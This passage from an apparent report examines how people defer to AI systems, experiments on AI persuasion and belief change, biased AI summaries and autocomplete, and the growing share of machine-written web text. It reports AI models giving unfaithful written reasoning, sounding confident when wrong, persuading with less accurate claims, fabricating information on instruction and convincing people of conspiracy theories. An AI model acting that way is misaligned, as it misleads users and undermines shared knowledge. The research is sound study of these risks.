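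A novice who cannot assess an argument can still check which expert has a ready answer to every objection. This test was always weak, and it is weaker for language models, which answer fluently whether or not they are right. Marchal and colleagues cite research showing that a model's written reasoning can be a plausible justification for an answer it reached in some other way. If no human can follow the real reasoning, the test fails altogether.

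A confident tone is no better a guide to whether an answer is right. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were accurate, and none repeated the main misinformation on the more sensitive topics. But the chatbots sometimes presented outdated facts as current. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister in mid-September 2026, although Andy Burnham had succeeded him in July. Several chatbots gave the right year for England's last major football trophy on some days and the wrong one on others. Full Fact's chief executive said the chatbots sounded equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

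Chatbots also rarely decline to answer. In the EBU test, they refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. One possible explanation, which the report cites from OpenAI researchers, is that developers' scoring gives models credit for a lucky guess but none for admitting uncertainty.

Agreement among experts is stronger evidence when they reached their views separately. Goldman points out that a follower who would believe anything his guru said adds nothing to the guru's word. If two independent sources are each right 95% of the time and give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, that answer is right 99.7% of the time, compared with 95% if one source copies the other. Agreement between two chatbots falls between these cases, depending on how far they share their errors.

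Credentials depend on examiners who know the field. Marchal and colleagues want developers and experts to agree on a required level of competence in each field and to test systems against it before release. But if examiners cannot follow a machine's reasoning, they can grade only its answers, which makes the credential a kind of track record.

Maria can still ask about interests and biases, because she can find out who profits from a recommendation without understanding the recommendation itself. That helps her guard against a company that slants its product's answers, but not against unintentional errors.

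A track record remains the most useful way to judge an expert when the expert is a machine that surpasses human intelligence. In Goldman's example, a novice cannot follow an astronomer's calculation of when an eclipse will occur, but she can look up on the predicted day and see whether it does. People could likewise check a machine's forecasts, its designs for bridges and its predictions about which drugs will work, even if nobody understood how it arrived at them.

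One person is unlikely to make enough checks to collect such a record, however. For Maria to be 95% confident that a machine errs less than 1% of the time, she would need to see about 300 correct answers in a row, all on questions similar to hers. She may also learn of an error only after it has hurt her, as when a voter discovers that a deadline has passed. Institutions can run the checks for her, but then she has to trust the institutions.

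A track record also covers only questions that people can eventually check. A machine might forecast a thousand elections correctly and still be wrong about why an ancient empire fell. To believe its explanation, people would have to assume that its forecasting skill carried over to history, which the record could not show.

Marchal and colleagues propose a different kind of check for machines that surpass human knowledge. Evaluators would look at how a system reached its conclusion, including whether its reasoning is consistent and whether anyone could test the result. The system would also have to state what would prove it wrong. This could work where people can follow each step of the reasoning but not the whole. In mathematics, a simple program that people understand can check a proof too long for anyone to read, but few other subjects have such a dependable check.

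### Whether a machine can testify

When Maria's pharmacist tells her to avoid grapefruit juice, he means to inform her and he vouches for what he says. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can do anything similar. If it cannot, believing a chatbot is more like reading a thermometer than taking someone's word.

In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (2020), Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller suggest that a machine's output can count as "quasi-testimony", which plays a similar part in people's lives to testimony but is not the same thing. On the standard view, only people testify, because only people have the necessary beliefs and intentions. Freiman and Miller list four ways machines differ from human speakers: they do not speak playfully or imaginatively, they follow scripts within a narrow context, they make different kinds of mistakes, and they lack moral worth.

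They wrote before chatbots came into general use, and the first two differences no longer hold up well, since a language model will write a limerick or change the subject on request. The difference in mistakes remains, as a person who knew the date of a Pope's death would hardly name him as the current Pope in the same answer. The difference in moral standing also remains, at least in most people's view of current systems.

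Rico Hauswald goes further in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), arguing that AI systems can be authorities. Critics usually object that an authority deliberately passes on its beliefs by testimony, and a machine has neither beliefs nor intentions. Hauswald replies that this account of authority is too narrow. Marchal and colleagues similarly hold that a system can be a source of knowledge if it tracks the truth reliably, regardless of what goes on inside it.

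For the argument about deference, Hauswald's side has the stronger case. The calculation that gave 89% doesn't depend on whether the machine means what it says, and people learn a great deal from instruments that don't mean anything by their readings.

The other side has a point about responsibility. The pharmacist knows that Maria can complain to his regulator if he gives careless advice, so she has a reason to trust him that does not depend on his record. A chatbot has no licence to lose, and although its maker can be held to account, the maker did not write the particular answer and may never see it. People who said nothing wrong may also get some of the blame for a machine's mistakes. In BBC research that the EBU cites, 42% of British adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors.

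### What people do with the answers

Experiments on over-reliance test whether people follow a machine when they should not. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people short reasoning puzzles that tempt most readers into a wrong answer. Some participants could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first of three experiments, people with the assistant scored about 25 percentage points higher than people without it when its answers were right, and about 15 points lower when its answers were wrong.

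Following a wrong answer can be reasonable, since someone who sensibly defers to a source that is right 95% of the time will still be wrong the other 5%. If the effects in the experiment stayed the same size, access to the assistant would raise average scores as long as it was right more than about 38% of the time. Still, people could have checked these puzzles in a minute or two, and many who had the means to catch the error did not use them.

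The way a system words its answers affects how well people judge them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people overestimated how often a model's answers were correct when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. People judged better when the researchers changed the wording to match the model's measured confidence.

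Kim and colleagues (2024) tested a simpler change in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, in which 404 people answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with a first-person expression of doubt, participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of its mistakes, though they still accepted some. Both experiments suggest that people will adjust their trust when they get a useful signal. Current chatbots seldom give one, and many people do not seem to expect it. The EBU reports that just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, told the BBC that they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately.

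These experiments measure what people do within a single session. A belief that lasts, and that a person goes on to act on, matters more for what a community holds in common. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, call the process by which people come to rely on AI for such beliefs "belief offloading". They define it as using an outside resource, in this case an AI system, to form, maintain or revise a belief, and they set three conditions:

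- **Uptake.** The person adopts the belief at least partly because of what the system said.
- **Formation.** She reasons from the belief or acts on it.
- **Integration.** The belief persists and keeps guiding her in other situations.

Maria would meet all three if she learned from the chatbot that grapefruit juice was harmless, drank it every morning and later recommended it to her sister. She would not meet them if she asked the chatbot to collect the arguments on each side and then made up her own mind. Guingrich and colleagues call this second case delegation.

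The paper's definition at first requires all three conditions, but the paper later allows that the first two may be enough and that the third marks the point at which the belief has become stable. On the looser reading, a single dinner at a restaurant that a chatbot recommended could count. The stricter reading covers rarer and more important cases. The paper offers no data on how common either kind of case is.

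One of its distinctions bears directly on common belief. A person can offload to a machine the question of which news sources are reliable, then form many beliefs by trusting those sources. The machine's answer thus shapes what she believes about topics she may never ask a machine about. Some people already ask chatbots to assess news sources, so this could be happening now, but nobody has measured how long such judgments last or how many other beliefs depend on them.

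### True beliefs without understanding

If people who get their answers from machines stop discussing the questions in places where others could learn from the discussion, the premise that deferring harms nobody else is false. Maria can also lose something by deferring, even when the answer she gets is true.

Hila says a belief can be well founded because it comes from a reliable source or because the believer grasps the reasons for it, which he calls reflective justification. He argues that language models can supply only reliability, that only reflective justification produces knowledge, and that people who settle for reliable answers weaken the grounds for their own beliefs.

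Someone who cannot evaluate the reasons for a belief can still meet Hila's standard by consistently checking how reliable her sources are. Her duty to understand applies only within her own field, so the duty to understand pharmacology falls on Maria's pharmacist rather than on Maria. Requiring everyone to evaluate the reasons themselves would leave people with very little knowledge, since, as Hardwig showed, almost everything they believe about science and medicine rests on reasons they have never examined.

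Understanding also has practical uses that a true belief lacks, such as finding mistakes. When Full Fact asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, Gemini once answered 12,210. According to TRT Haber, the fact-checkers found that Gemini had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526, but had not subtracted the arrivals on 1 August itself. Someone who knew only the final number could not have found the mistake, however intelligent they were.

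Knowing the reason for a belief also helps with new cases. Grapefruit juice is risky with some blood-pressure pills because it blocks a gut enzyme that breaks down part of the drug, so more of it reaches the blood. Seville oranges, which are often used in marmalade, can have the same effect. If Maria knows only that she should avoid grapefruit juice, she has a true belief and will probably act on it correctly for years. A good chatbot might mention Seville oranges without being asked, as a good pharmacist might. If it doesn't, she can ask whether marmalade is safe, but she would first have to suspect a problem.

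## How far talking with an AI system changes people's beliefs

Someone who asks a chatbot about Seville oranges probably has no opinion on them, so almost any answer will give her a new belief. A view she already holds is harder to change. In large experiments on policy questions, a conversation of about ten minutes with an AI system instructed to persuade moved people's views by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale. Most of that shift faded within months.

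### How a persuasion trial works

In a typical trial, people rate from 0 to 100 how much they agree with a statement, such as "The government should raise the tax on flights". The researchers then randomly split them into two groups. One group talks with an AI system that argues for the statement, while the control group talks with one about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. Everybody then rates the statement again, and some researchers ask a third time weeks or months later.

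Suppose both groups start at an average of 40, and the group that talked with the AI finishes at 52 while the control group finishes at 42. The effect of the conversation is 10 points, because the first group's average would have risen 2 points anyway. Ratings drift for many reasons, including regression to the mean, in which people who gave an extreme rating once tend to give a slightly milder one the next time.

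An average effect of 10 points can come from everyone moving a little or from a few people moving a long way, so it does not mean that 10% of people changed sides. To find out how many did, researchers have to count the people who crossed the middle of the scale.

### Policies and candidates

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. They had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. The conversations shifted people's views by an average of 9.4 points. The shift was 11.8 points for a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, more than for larger models such as GPT-4.5. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the initial effect remained. The researchers also estimated that the most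 persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift views by 15.9 points overall, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

American voters shifted less when the subject was a presidential candidate. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had voters in three countries talk with a chatbot that argued for one of two leading candidates. They also tested a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. The American part had 2,306 participants before the 2024 election, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*. The website The Doctor Will See You Now reported that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and a pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland the shifts were about 10 points.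 Roughly a third of the effect lasted more than a month.

Petrova (2025) reports in *AI can change political opinions* that even 3.9 points is about four times the effect of the advertisements researchers tested in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns, and that the conversations took only about six minutes. The gap between the United States and the other two countries may reflect how much Americans had already heard about both candidates. The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia.

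### Machines against expert persuaders

Judging whether 10 points is a lot requires knowing what a skilled person would achieve in the same conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues matched members of the British public with either an AI system or a human persuader, without telling them which. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000.

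| Persuader | Preparation | Effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | none | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | a week's notice of the issues; typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | about three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | about eight hours of paid research, on issues they chose | 8.3 |
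| The same debaters after coaching | about eight more hours, studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI systems held to the debaters' speed and message length | none | about 10 |
| AI systems without those limits | none | about 13 |

The researchers also estimated a separate effect for each of 275 people, and none was exceptionally persuasive. The largest effect was 9.9 points, for a coached debater.

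The AI system's advantage also held for donations of real money, at least in small sums. In another experiment, participants talked with an AI system or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Both advantages shrank with time. In September 2026 the researchers resurveyed 2,782 participants from the attitude experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect among them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers found no lasting effect of either the AI or the human persuaders on donations.

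The human persuaders were also strangers who could communicate only by typing. A teacher, a family doctor or an old friend has a standing with the listener that a stranger lacks, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AI's advantage may not hold against such people. The result therefore applies more to campaign workers than to teachers, doctors and friends, who are the sources machines would have to displace.

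### Correcting false beliefs

Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* in 2024 that talking with an AI system weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. Believers described a conspiracy theory and their reasons for accepting it, and the AI system then argued against those reasons. Belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's ratings spread) in one comparison and 1.15 in another, whereas ordinary corrections usually have modest effects. The results challenged the explanation many psychologists used to accept, that evidence has little effect on people who believe conspiracy theories because such beliefs serve needs other than accuracy.

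In *Just the Facts*, the same three researchers (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) repeated the procedure with 2,193 American adults to try to find out why it worked, using newer models in the second of two experiments. In that experiment, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 after the standard conversation, and by 1.4 points in the control group. Of the people who began above the middle of the scale, 23% finished below it, compared with 1.5% of the control group. Most participants therefore still believed their theory afterwards, but with less confidence.

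In the first experiment, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time. They told some participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds. For others, they presented the exchange as a debate, instructed the AI to inform rather than persuade, or halved the length of its messages. None of these changes made a detectable difference. But when the AI had to persuade without facts or reasoned argument, belief fell by 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard version.

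Each of these comparisons could reliably detect only a difference of at least 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the whole effect, so they could have missed a feature that accounted for a quarter of the AI's success. Costello and other colleagues reported in a 2026 preprint that language models can also effectively convince people to believe conspiracy theories.

### Why the conversations work

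Of the explanations researchers have proposed, the number of factual claims has the best support. In the 2025 British trials, each model received one of eight persuasion strategies at random. Models told to supply facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to people's moral values and "deep canvassing", in which campaigners draw people out about their own experience, both did worse than that basic instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

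The contest with the debaters supports the same conclusion. With no limit on length, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words at a time and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' pace and length, it made about 12 claims per conversation and did no better than the coached debaters.

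That comparison does not isolate the effect of the claims, because the slower AI also wrote less and kept people waiting. In *Just the Facts*, the shorter messages contained about 18 claims per conversation instead of 26, and the effect did not shrink. A few claims may be enough when they answer the specific reasons a person gave, but the experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest drop.

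Personalisation has added little to persuasion in the largest trials, though it is perhaps the cause people have feared most. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models information about the participants, sometimes including their age, party and ideology, which made the models an average of 0.4 points more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

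Some earlier evidence for tailoring relied on different measures. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, for example, people rated messages that matched their politics as more persuasive and were willing to donate slightly more to politicians who used them. But as *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* notes about this kind of research, people can think better of a message without changing their attitude. A system in conversation can also respond to whatever the person says, so a profile of them may add little.

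An AI system never gets tired or cross, which may also help explain its persuasiveness, but the evidence is mixed. The AI at debaters' speed kept people talking for 6.4 exchanges, compared with 4.7 for the coached debaters, but the longer conversations did not make it more persuasive. In the conspiracy research, a single message that answered the person's stated reasons had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation. Conversation mattered more in the 2025 trials, where it was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message.

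Larger models are somewhat more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training with ten times as much computing power adds 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size but with different further training, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also raised a small open model from about 6 points to 9 by having it draft at least 12 replies at every turn and sending the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. In the contests with debaters and canvassers, which ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and used a mix of older and newer models, the AI systems averaged about 13 points. That is not far above the best results of early 2025, though the issues and instructions differed. These figures give no sign that AI persuasiveness is rising as steeply as other AI abilities have.

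People might also change their minds because they regard AI as an authority. Across three conspiracy experiments, those who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, but the beliefs of people with low trust still shifted by 10.7 points. In the contest with human persuaders, participants did not know whether their partner was a human or an AI.

### What the extra claims cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to check more than 466,000 claims that AI models made in the 2025 trials, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The system rated 81% of the claims as accurate. Settings that made the models more persuasive usually lowered that share. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

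Being false does not seem to make a claim more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate, but it did not persuade people more. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, an author of both 2025 papers, told Science News for *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

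In the 2026 contest, participants were barely more likely to feel that the persuader had lied when a larger share of the persuader's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

The evidence on facts may be only partly reassuring. People who respond to arguments are not deferring blindly, but a person who hears 37 claims in about 14 minutes can check very few of them. She may judge the argument for herself while trusting the machine for its premises. Her position is then close to that of Hardwig's layperson, except that she may feel that she has seen the evidence.

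### Influence without argument

Some AI systems influence people who have not asked for an opinion. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages about publicly debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary, while others had one that stressed either benefits or harms. Each kind of summary moved attitudes in the direction it stressed by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries that stressed harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, but those that stressed benefits had no clear effect on either.

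A quarter of a standard deviation is a small effect, but it came from a short summary on a results page. More than half of people in the nine countries the Reuters Institute surveyed see or use such summaries in a given week. Because the experiment used invented pages, it doesn't show how often real summaries lean to one side.

Writing assistants can have a similar influence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set to suggest text for one side. The suggestions influenced both their posts and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

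*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) also found that biased autocomplete suggestions shifted people's attitudes. It tested 2,582 people, most of whom did not notice the bias. The topics included the death penalty and votes for people with criminal convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The news aggregator Particle.news, in *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, puts the shift at roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, or an eighth of the scale, even among people who did not accept the suggested text. If that second-hand figure is right, a few slanted suggestions shifted attitudes about as much as a ten-minute argument did, though the two scales do not convert exactly.

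AI writing suggestions moved people more than a set of ready-made arguments did, as Digital Watch reported in *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, so reading the same points may not be enough to produce the effect. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. People who write with such an assistant stop searching their memory for ideas and start assessing and elaborating the ones on the screen. By the end of a paragraph, they have spent several minutes developing a view that the software proposed, and whoever configures the software can choose that view.

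### Whether warnings help

Evidence conflicts on whether warnings make people less susceptible to AI persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned some participants before a political conversation that developers or others can prompt a language model to persuade, and that it may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the change in participants' views by about half, or around two points on a 100-point scale. It worked just as well without disclosing which side the AI would take, and it did not significantly lower people's general trust in AI. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

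Mor Naaman, one of the researchers who studied the writing assistants, told Scientific American that they had warned people "before, and after, to be careful," but that nothing helped. In the conspiracy research, telling participants that the AI meant to change their minds also made no detectable difference.

Differences in what the warnings say may partly explain the conflicting findings. Someone warned that an AI may be leaving out the other side's facts has a reason to discount its case on housing policy, where there are good arguments on both sides. The same warning is less help to a conspiracy theorist when the AI arguing against the theory has its facts mostly right. It also gives a writer little to dispute when an AI influences her through the sentences it helps her write. No one yet knows whether a warning still works after someone has read it many times.

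### Outside paid studies

An obvious objection to all these trials is that researchers pay people to take part, while people outside a study ignore most attempts to persuade them. Researchers also remove inattentive participants. Orchinik and Rand, for example, recruited 2,361 people for their first experiment and excluded 312 who failed attention or bot checks.

Participants in the 2025 British trials could have stopped after two exchanges and still been paid, but on average they stayed for seven. This is some evidence that people find these conversations engaging once they begin, but not of how many would begin one unpaid. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that 14 minutes of sustained discussion would be hard to reproduce elsewhere, and that the number of people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is. They also argue that effects lasting months are hard to put down to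 politeness towards the researchers. This is a good reply to the concern that participants only reported new views to please the researchers, but it does not address whether people would have such conversations outside a trial.

Field evidence is still limited. Their paper cites reports from 2026 that campaigns have begun to use AI for two-way text conversations with voters, including a case study by the company Convos on a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. These reports show that campaigns use the technique, but not that it wins votes. The donation experiment comes closer to real behaviour, but at most £1 was at stake, and the researchers list candidate choice among the outcomes that still need testing.

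Pew's October survey found that 8% of American adults were using chatbots for information about the US midterm elections. If every one of them had a conversation as one-sided as those in the 2024 trial and moved 3.9 points in the same direction, the average shift across all adults would be about 0.3 points on the scale of candidate preference. The assumption is extreme, since it requires all the chatbots to favour one candidate and all their users to start out on the other side.

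The objection about attention is weaker for people who consult a chatbot by choice. Adam Johnson, the West Virginian who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, gave it more attention than any trial requires. But his chatbot presumably wasn't instructed to persuade him, whereas nearly every system in these trials was instructed to persuade. Chatbots may not need such instructions to change people's views, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which ordinary political conversations with them also did so.

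### One conversation and years of use

The trials mostly measure how one conversation changes one belief. Nobody knows how the effects of repeated conversations combine, so the trials are much less informative about someone who talks to the same system every day for years.

A rough calculation shows how uncertain the effect of repeated conversations is. Suppose a conversation moves a person 10 points, and she has a similar one on the same subject every month for ten months. The follow-ups suggest that about 40% of an effect remains after one month and about 15% after ten. A month after the last conversation, she would be about 4 points from her starting point if each conversation only restored the original 10-point shift, and between 15 and 40 points away if the effects added up.

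The higher figures assume that the tenth conversation is as persuasive as the first, which is unlikely if the system repeats its claims. A user might also talk to a system that flatters her existing views, which could leave them unchanged. The lower figure is more plausible if friends, newspapers and colleagues keep presenting opposing views between conversations, though a person who takes most of her questions to the chatbot would hear less from them.

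## How machine-written text enters the shared written record

Once somebody publishes a chatbot's answer, people who took no part in the conversation may read it as an ordinary web page, and AI systems may retrieve it or be trained on it. Recent estimates of the share of English-language web pages written by machines range from a tenth to a third.

### The route of one claim

Suppose a small health-supplement shop has a chatbot write an article for its website about grapefruit and blood-pressure pills. The article claims that grapefruit juice is safe if four hours pass before the next pill. That is false, because the juice can affect the gut enzyme for more than a day. The claim could then spread as follows.

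1. The shop publishes the article, since nobody there knows enough pharmacology to notice the error.
2. A search engine's crawler, a program that follows links and copies the pages it finds, adds the article to the index.
3. Someone asks an AI system how long to wait between juice and pill. The system retrieves the shop's article because few other pages address that exact question.
4. The system repeats the four-hour rule in its answer, perhaps with a link.
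5. A reader puts the rule in a newsletter she writes for a patients' group. Separately, a web archive copies the shop's page, and a developer uses the archive to train a new model.

The rule now appears on two websites, one of them written by a person. Anyone who checks will find two matching sources, though the second only copied the first. The invented disease "Bixonimania" spread in much the same way. People copied one another's mistakes before chatbots existed, but they had to write the articles themselves, which limited the number of articles.

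### How detectors distort the count

Nobody keeps a register of which pages machines wrote, so researchers rely on detectors, which are programs that estimate from a text's style whether a machine wrote it. Some, such as Pangram, are trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing. Others, such as Binoculars, measure how predictable the text is to a language model. Either kind can flag human writing by mistake (a false positive) or miss machine writing.

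False positives distort estimates of machine text most when machine text is rare. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of human text and catches 90% of machine text. If machines wrote 1,000 of 10,000 pages, it flags 900 machine pages and 180 human ones, which gives an estimate of 10.8% when the true share is 10%. If machines wrote only 100 of the pages, it flags 90 machine pages and 198 human ones. The estimate is then 2.9% when the true share is 1%, and people wrote more than two thirds of the flagged pages.

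Researchers who know a detector's error rates can correct its estimate of how much text is machine-written. If *r* is the reported share, *f* the false-positive rate and *s* the share of machine text that the detector catches, the true share is (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). But the error rates change with the type of text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set a detector to flag 1% of the human texts in a test collection. On real web pages from before 2022, when machines had written almost nothing, the same setting flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The false positives clustered on particular websites, so page templates may have triggered them.

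Researchers can correct for a detector's errors across a million pages, but those errors can still harm a single writer. Visokay and colleagues recount that in October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review because a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and the matter was unresolved when Visokay and colleagues wrote.

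### How much machines have written

In the same paper, Visokay and colleagues made the broadest estimate, sampling 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and correcting for detector errors. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for Pew Research Center, reported the share of 490,000 English pages from the same archive that a detector flagged as machine-written. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used the Internet Archive to study only newly published English pages.

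Researchers have also estimated how much text in newspapers and scientific papers is machine-written. Russell and colleagues, cited by Visokay and colleagues, checked 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers. *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (Nettasinghe and Zhao, 2026) cites a screening of writing style in biomedical papers. All the figures include text that a person wrote and an AI system then revised.

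| Type of text | Machine-written or machine-edited | Date | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages in all languages | about 24% | August 2026 | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected for errors |
| Web pages in English only | 32.8% | August 2026 | the same |
| Web pages in English (Pew) | 10% | July 2026 | Open Pangram, uncorrected |
| New web pages in English | about 35% | mid-2025 | Pangram v3 |
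| US newspaper articles | about 9% | summer 2025 | Pangram |
| Biomedical papers | 13.5% | 2024 | screening of writing style |

The two figures for English pages, 32.8% and Pew's 10%, are hard to reconcile, since both teams used Common Crawl and the same main detector. Correcting for detector errors raises Pew's figure only to a little under 13%, assuming a false-positive rate of about 1% and the catch rate of about 73% that Visokay and colleagues measured on fully machine-written English text. For the true share to be 32.8%, the detector, at Pew's setting, would have had to miss about seven in ten machine-written pages.

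Pew Research Center's count may have missed many pages that people had only edited with AI. Its detector setting was stricter, flagging about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, while the other team's flagged 4.5% of English ones. The other team also left out pages with under 500 characters of text. Both figures are uncertain. Pew got similar totals when it ran 62,370 of its pages through a commercial version of the detector, which is some evidence that its count isn't far too low, but the same company made both versions. The higher figure depends almost entirely on one detector and on assumptions about how much it misses, because another detector, Binoculars, was barely better than chance on real web pages.

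The direction of change is much clearer. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share across all languages rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. Both teams also found far more machine text on .com sites than on American university and government sites.

The machine-written share is higher among new pages than across the whole web because many older pages predate ChatGPT. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, similar to the figure from Dolezal and colleagues a year earlier. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and those may not be typical. The marketing firm Graphite found that the machine-written share of new English articles rose sharply at first but stayed roughly level from early 2025 to early 2026. Even when the share among new pages is level, the share across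 the whole web can still rise, because the new pages are added to older ones that people wrote.

Russell and colleagues found machine-written text in newspapers mostly at small local outlets. These outlets are often the only ones to cover the minor elections that some voters ask chatbots about.

The evidence of machine-written text on Wikipedia is only indirect. Nettasinghe and Zhao fitted equations to Wikipedia's monthly numbers of new pages, active editors and page views before and after the release of ChatGPT. The coefficient for machine contributions rose from almost zero to 0.96, while the coefficient for human contributions fell from 0.70 to 0.22. These coefficients are not shares of Wikipedia's entries, and the researchers did not examine the text of any entry. They used page views as a proxy for people's use of AI, so anything that made new pages follow page views more closely than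 editor numbers would look like machine writing.

A larger share of machine-written text does not necessarily mean more errors. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between the amount of machine-written text in a month's new pages and the rate of false statements in them, although most of the American adults they surveyed expected a link. They compared only 33 months, too few to rule out a modest effect. They did find that machine-written pages resembled one another more than human-written ones did.

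### Which pages AI systems retrieve

Machine text is most common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it appears on 27.5% of pages in the least-connected group of sites, which is mostly small businesses, clubs and personal sites, and on 11.6% in the best-connected group, which includes the Internet Archive and the European Union's site. Someone who followed links at random would often land on well-connected sites and so would see less machine text than the overall average suggests.

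But AI systems often cite obscure pages. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The 25 most-cited sites, led by Wikipedia, received 24% of the citations, and 59% of all cited sites appeared only once. Pangram classified about 16% of the sources it could analyze as machine-written, and 97% of those came from outside the top 25. The supplement shop's article is the kind of page that reaches readers through these citations.

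The share of machine-written sources ranged from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot. These figures are probably underestimates. When Allaham and Diakopoulos tested the detector Pangram on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as machine-written, it missed 31%.

Druck and Smith, who work for Graphite, got a very different result for ChatGPT in *RAG Collapse* (2026). Using another detector, GPTZero, they found that 42.7% of the sources ChatGPT cited in June 2026 appeared to be machine-written. They mostly asked for comparisons, such as the best restaurants in a city, and companies have an obvious reason to publish pages that answer those questions. For their more general questions, the share was 27.5%. Because the type of question makes such a large difference, we can't use either figure to estimate how much ChatGPT's answers rely on machine-written text in general.

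### When a model retrieves its own answers

*RAG Collapse* mainly examines what happens when a model retrieves an article based on one of its own earlier answers. (Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means answering with the help of retrieved documents.) Druck and Smith ran 1,528 simulations with 1,019 questions and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Each simulation began with pages that ChatGPT or Google's search summaries had actually cited. The model answered the question ten times using those pages. The researchers then had it expand an answer into an online article without changing the substance, added the article to the sources, and had the model answer ten more times. They repeated this for up to 30 rounds, in three versions:

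- **Replace All.** New articles by the model replaced all the sources in every round.
- **Replace One.** A new article replaced one original source in each round.
- **Search.** The original pages stayed available. Each new article joined them, and a search tool chose the ten most relevant passages.

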